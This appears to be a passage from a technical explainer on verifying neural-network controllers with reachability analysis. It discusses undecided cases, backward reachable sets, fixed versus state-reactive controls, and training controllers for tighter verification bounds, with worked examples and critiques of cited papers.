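When the program splits only x, the undecided share stops falling at 6 percent because the program still treats p as one wide interval. Splitting p as well leaves almost nothing undecided, but the finest run takes 31 seconds instead of 0.16.

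A failed verification is much easier to diagnose when the outer range's overestimate has a known bound. Wetzlinger and colleagues compute such a bound, ε, for linear plants without a network. If the outer range extends past the allowed limit by more than ε, the violation is real. They warn that common tools for linear systems leave this bound unknown and can therefore report spurious counterexamples. Engineers who analyse a nonlinear loop with a neural controller usually have no such bound either.

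### True sets that just touch the unsafe set

Some cases remain undecided however long the refinement continues. Suppose the limit in the tanh loop is exactly the true maximum, 1 − 0.5·tanh(1). No value exceeds it, so the system is safe. But this number has infinitely many digits, so any outer end that a computer calculates is slightly above it and the alarm persists. The inner end never exceeds the true maximum, so it never proves a violation. The case also remains undecided if the requirement forbids the limit itself. The system is then unsafe, but only at the maximum, which the computed inner interval never includes.

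Cases close to the limit can be decided, but they take a lot of computation. Halving the width of the pieces divides the slack of the mean-value bounds by about four, so a case with half the margin needs about 1.4 times as many pieces per variable, or eight times as many in total for six variables.

Goubault and colleagues note that guaranteed numerical methods generally return an empty inner approximation when the set being approximated has no volume. One remedy they mention is to relax the constraints slightly. For a safety limit L, the engineer can choose a small tolerance δ and have the program prove either that no value exceeds L + δ or that some value exceeds L. Both statements are true when the maximum lies between L and L + δ, so at least one always holds with a margin of δ/2 or more. Bounds that converge to the true maximum will therefore eventually prove one of them.

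### Would another control have helped?

A proved violation shows that the closed loop as a whole fails its requirement. The cause may be the network, weak brakes, a starting box that is too large, or a requirement that no controller could meet.

Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second. It can brake at up to 5 metres per second squared, which stops it within 20²/(2·5) = 40 metres. The network brakes at only 3 metres per second squared, so it needs about 67 metres. If the car starts 50 metres away, the network causes a collision that full braking would have prevented. If it starts 30 metres away, no controller can prevent the collision.

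The test has to start from the initial state of the run. A car that started 100 metres from an obstacle and is still travelling at 20 metres per second when it is 30 metres away can no longer avoid a collision, but the network could have braked earlier.

Three sets of starting states are relevant for an unsafe target:

| Starting states from which | In the example |
|---|---|
| some permitted control leads to a collision | at least all those up to 67 metres |
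| the network's control leads to a collision | up to 67 metres |
| every permitted control leads to a collision | up to 40 metres |

According to *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, earlier work used "backward reachable set" for the states from which some admissible control leads to the target set, and "backward projection set" for the states from which the network's own policy does. The backward reachable set contains the backward projection set, so a program computing the latter can limit its search to the former. But when the target is a crash, a state's membership in the backward reachable set does not show whether the network is to blame, because the set includes states from which only bad control causes a crash. To rule out the network as the cause, one must show that every admissible control fails from that state.

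When the target is a goal, the backward reachable set shows whether another control would have reached it from a state where the network fails. Some control would have if the state is in the set, and none would have if it is outside.

Without disturbances, one validated run with a different sequence of commands can prove that a violation was avoidable. Proving that it was unavoidable is harder because it requires ruling out every sequence. With disturbances, even proving that the violation was avoidable requires a set rather than a single run, because the alternative control has to work against every disturbance.

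### Bounding the states where some control works

The 2026 method by Goubault and colleagues computes inner and outer approximations of the set

The set contains every x₀ for which there is a u such that, for all w, there is an s in [0, T] with φ(s; x₀, u, w) in G.

These are the starting states from which some control u brings the system into the goal G by time T, whatever the disturbance w. The program divides the domain into boxes and applies the mean-value bounds for several layers of quantifiers to each one. If the bounds prove that every state in a box has a suitable control, the program adds the box to the inner approximation. If they prove that no state in the box has one, the program discards it. Otherwise, the program splits the box and tests the smaller boxes, stopping at a chosen minimum size. The outer approximation consists of the inner boxes and the undecided boxes.

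The program can also split the ranges of u and w to tighten the bounds. When trying to accept a box, it tests individual controls from a finite list against every piece of the disturbance range. When trying to discard a box, it tests individual disturbances against every piece of the control range.

One of the examples is a vehicle that drives at speed 1 while a disturbance changes its forward speed by up to 0.01. It starts between −0.1 and 0.1 and has to reach a position between 0.49 and 1 within half a second. When the disturbance slows it the most, it covers 0.495, so a hand calculation shows that it succeeds from −0.005 upwards. If it missed the goal from 0, the network's steering would be the cause, whereas no steering could have prevented a miss from −0.05.

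Goubault and colleagues correctly prove that the starts from 0.05 to 0.1 succeed. They also state that every start from −0.1 to 0 fails, which is wrong for those above −0.005. Their formula also treats the vehicle's initial heading and sideways position as free choices, whereas judging a particular run would require fixing both at their actual values.

How much remains undecided depends heavily on the splitting. In another example, the method searches a square for positions that stay at least 0.5 away from the hand of a moving robot arm. Without splitting the time interval, 93 percent of the square was undecided. Splitting reduced this to 9.2 percent in 5.3 seconds, and finer pieces reduced it to 0.8 percent in 291 seconds. None of the examples contains a neural network.

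### Fixed controls and controls that react

In this method, u is a fixed value or a list of fixed values chosen in advance. Goubault and colleagues call searching over functions a much more intricate problem and do not attempt it. A neural controller is a function, because its command depends on the state it measures.

The difference matters when there are disturbances. For example, a system might have next state x + u + w, with u between −1 and 1 and w between −0.5 and 0.5. It starts at 0 and must end within g of 0 after two steps.

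| Type of control | What it can do | Smallest g it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | set both commands to 0 | 1 |
| Reacts to the state | cancel the first disturbance | 0.5 |
| Knows the disturbances beforehand | cancel both | 0 |

For a goal with g = 0.7, no fixed control is certain to succeed, but a controller that reads the state is. A network's failure may therefore be avoidable even when every fixed control fails. If some fixed control does succeed from a state where the network fails, the failure is due to the network.

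The network is not the cause of the failure if a single disturbance defeats every control, even one chosen with full knowledge of that disturbance, because a controller that only reacts to the state can do no better. No such disturbance exists in the example with g = 0.7. For g = 0.3, neither test gives an answer, because fixed controls fail but a control chosen with foreknowledge succeeds. Showing that reacting to the state is not enough requires a separate argument.

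The robust sets from the first section, which allow a different start for each disturbance, are easy to misinterpret here. In the 2019 paper, Goubault and Putot let the car's two gains vary and compute its minimal reachable set, which contains only the states that the car can reach under all allowed gains. Because this set contains no position beyond 0.95 in the first four seconds, they conclude that some choice of gains keeps the car below 0.95 from every start.

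The conclusion does not follow. Solving the car's equations for a target position of 1 gives the following positions after four seconds:

| Gains | Positions over all starts |
|---|---|
| Slowest allowed | 0.950 to 0.961 |
| Fastest allowed | 0.969 to 0.976 |

No position is in both ranges, so the minimal set is empty at that time. Yet the car can pass 0.95 with either choice. Proving that some gains are safe requires fixing one pair of gains at a time and computing an ordinary outer set for it.

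### Safe controllers that are hard to bound

The controller and the bounds are arguably not separate causes of a failed verification, because the slack in the bounds also depends on the controller. Some safe networks are much harder to bound than others.

Two networks can even behave identically and get different verdicts. Let the next state be x + u with x in [−1, 1], and consider the controllers

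u = −0.5·(ReLU(x + 1) − 1) and u = −0.5·(ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)).

Both networks output −0.5x for every state in the box, so the next state is always between −0.5 and 0.5. In the first network the neuron is always active, and a zonotope analysis gives exactly this range. In the second network both neurons switch at 0. Enclosing each neuron between parallel lines adds an error of up to 0.25 to the command and gives the range [−0.75, 0.75]. With a limit of 0.6, the analysis verifies the first controller and leaves the second undecided. If the box is split at 0, the analysis verifies the second controller as well.

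Whether a system is safe depends only on its behaviour, while the slack also depends on how the network's weights produce that behaviour and on the verification method. Unsafe behaviour and too much slack are distinct causes of a failed verification, but retraining the network can fix either one.

*Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett, 2025) shows this effect for trained controllers. At every training iteration, the method uses CROWN to compute a box around the reachable states at each time step. The training objective includes the boxes' distance from the goal, their overlap with the goal and the obstacles, and their volume. CROWN's bounds are differentiable, so gradient descent can adjust the weights to improve all of these at once.

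Two controllers trained for a unicycle model differed in the weight on the volume term, which was 4 for one and 0.05 for the other. Their sampled runs were almost identical, but CROWN's boxes were much tighter for the one trained with weight 4, so nearly all of the difference in the boxes must be slack. The evidence is a plot of one pair of controllers, without measured volumes.

In a second experiment, the unicycle had to reach a goal while avoiding two obstacles. An affine controller (a linear function of the state plus a constant) avoided both in all sampled runs, but the computed boxes overlapped one obstacle. Such a controller has no activations to relax, so the slack must come from the sines and cosines in the plant and from starting each step with a new box. A ReLU network with three hidden layers, trained with the same method, reached the goal in 24 steps, and its boxes avoided both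 obstacles.

Chaudhury and colleagues also trained a network to allow a proof with no time limit. They added a term that penalises changes in the boxes from step 22 onwards. After training, the box at step 23 lay inside the box at step 22, so a vehicle inside the step-22 box can never leave it. That box is about 5.5 long and 1.0 wide, while the goal measures 1 by 1, so the proof does not show that the vehicle stays at the goal.

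They see a practical advantage in getting tight bounds from a fast verifier, because a vehicle could then recompute the bounds during operation when its requirements change. By that standard, a safe controller has a defect if only a slow verifier can verify it. However, the training terms are penalties and do not guarantee safety, so the trained controller still needs a final check.

*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* reports similar results from 2026 for a quadrotor and for a robot that pushes a T-shaped object. The researchers added a penalty on the total width of the reachable sets to the usual training error. To keep training stable, they started with one-step predictions and a large initial uncertainty, then gradually lengthened the horizon and reduced the uncertainty. On 1,000 random starting sets, the resulting networks had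 substantially smaller computed reachable sets than normally trained networks and performed only slightly worse.

Computed sets can shrink because they are less loose, or because the controller steers neighbouring runs closer together, which makes the true reachable set smaller. The researchers estimated looseness by comparing the computed sets with the spread of 64 simulated runs per starting set. The new training brought the computed sets much closer to that spread. But the simulations used the true dynamics, not each learned model, so the comparison does not cleanly separate the two causes.

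The bounds also loosened over longer horizons. For the quadrotor controller, the median ratio of computed volume to sampled volume rose from 1.9 at the original horizon to 18.6 at five times that length. This excludes the 42 percent of runs with infinite computed volume. Splitting the starting set into eight pieces reduced the ratio to 6.2 and the share of infinite volumes to 24 percent.

Most reachability research still analyses controllers that are already trained. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) calls the use of reachability analysis during training "relatively underexplored". It lists only a few earlier attempts, including training with zonotopes and training that keeps a network's outputs out of forbidden regions.

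Retraining also does not show whether the old controller was unsafe or merely hard to bound, even if the new one passes verification. An engineer who has to know, for example because the old controller is already in use, still needs a violating run or a tighter outer bound for the old network.
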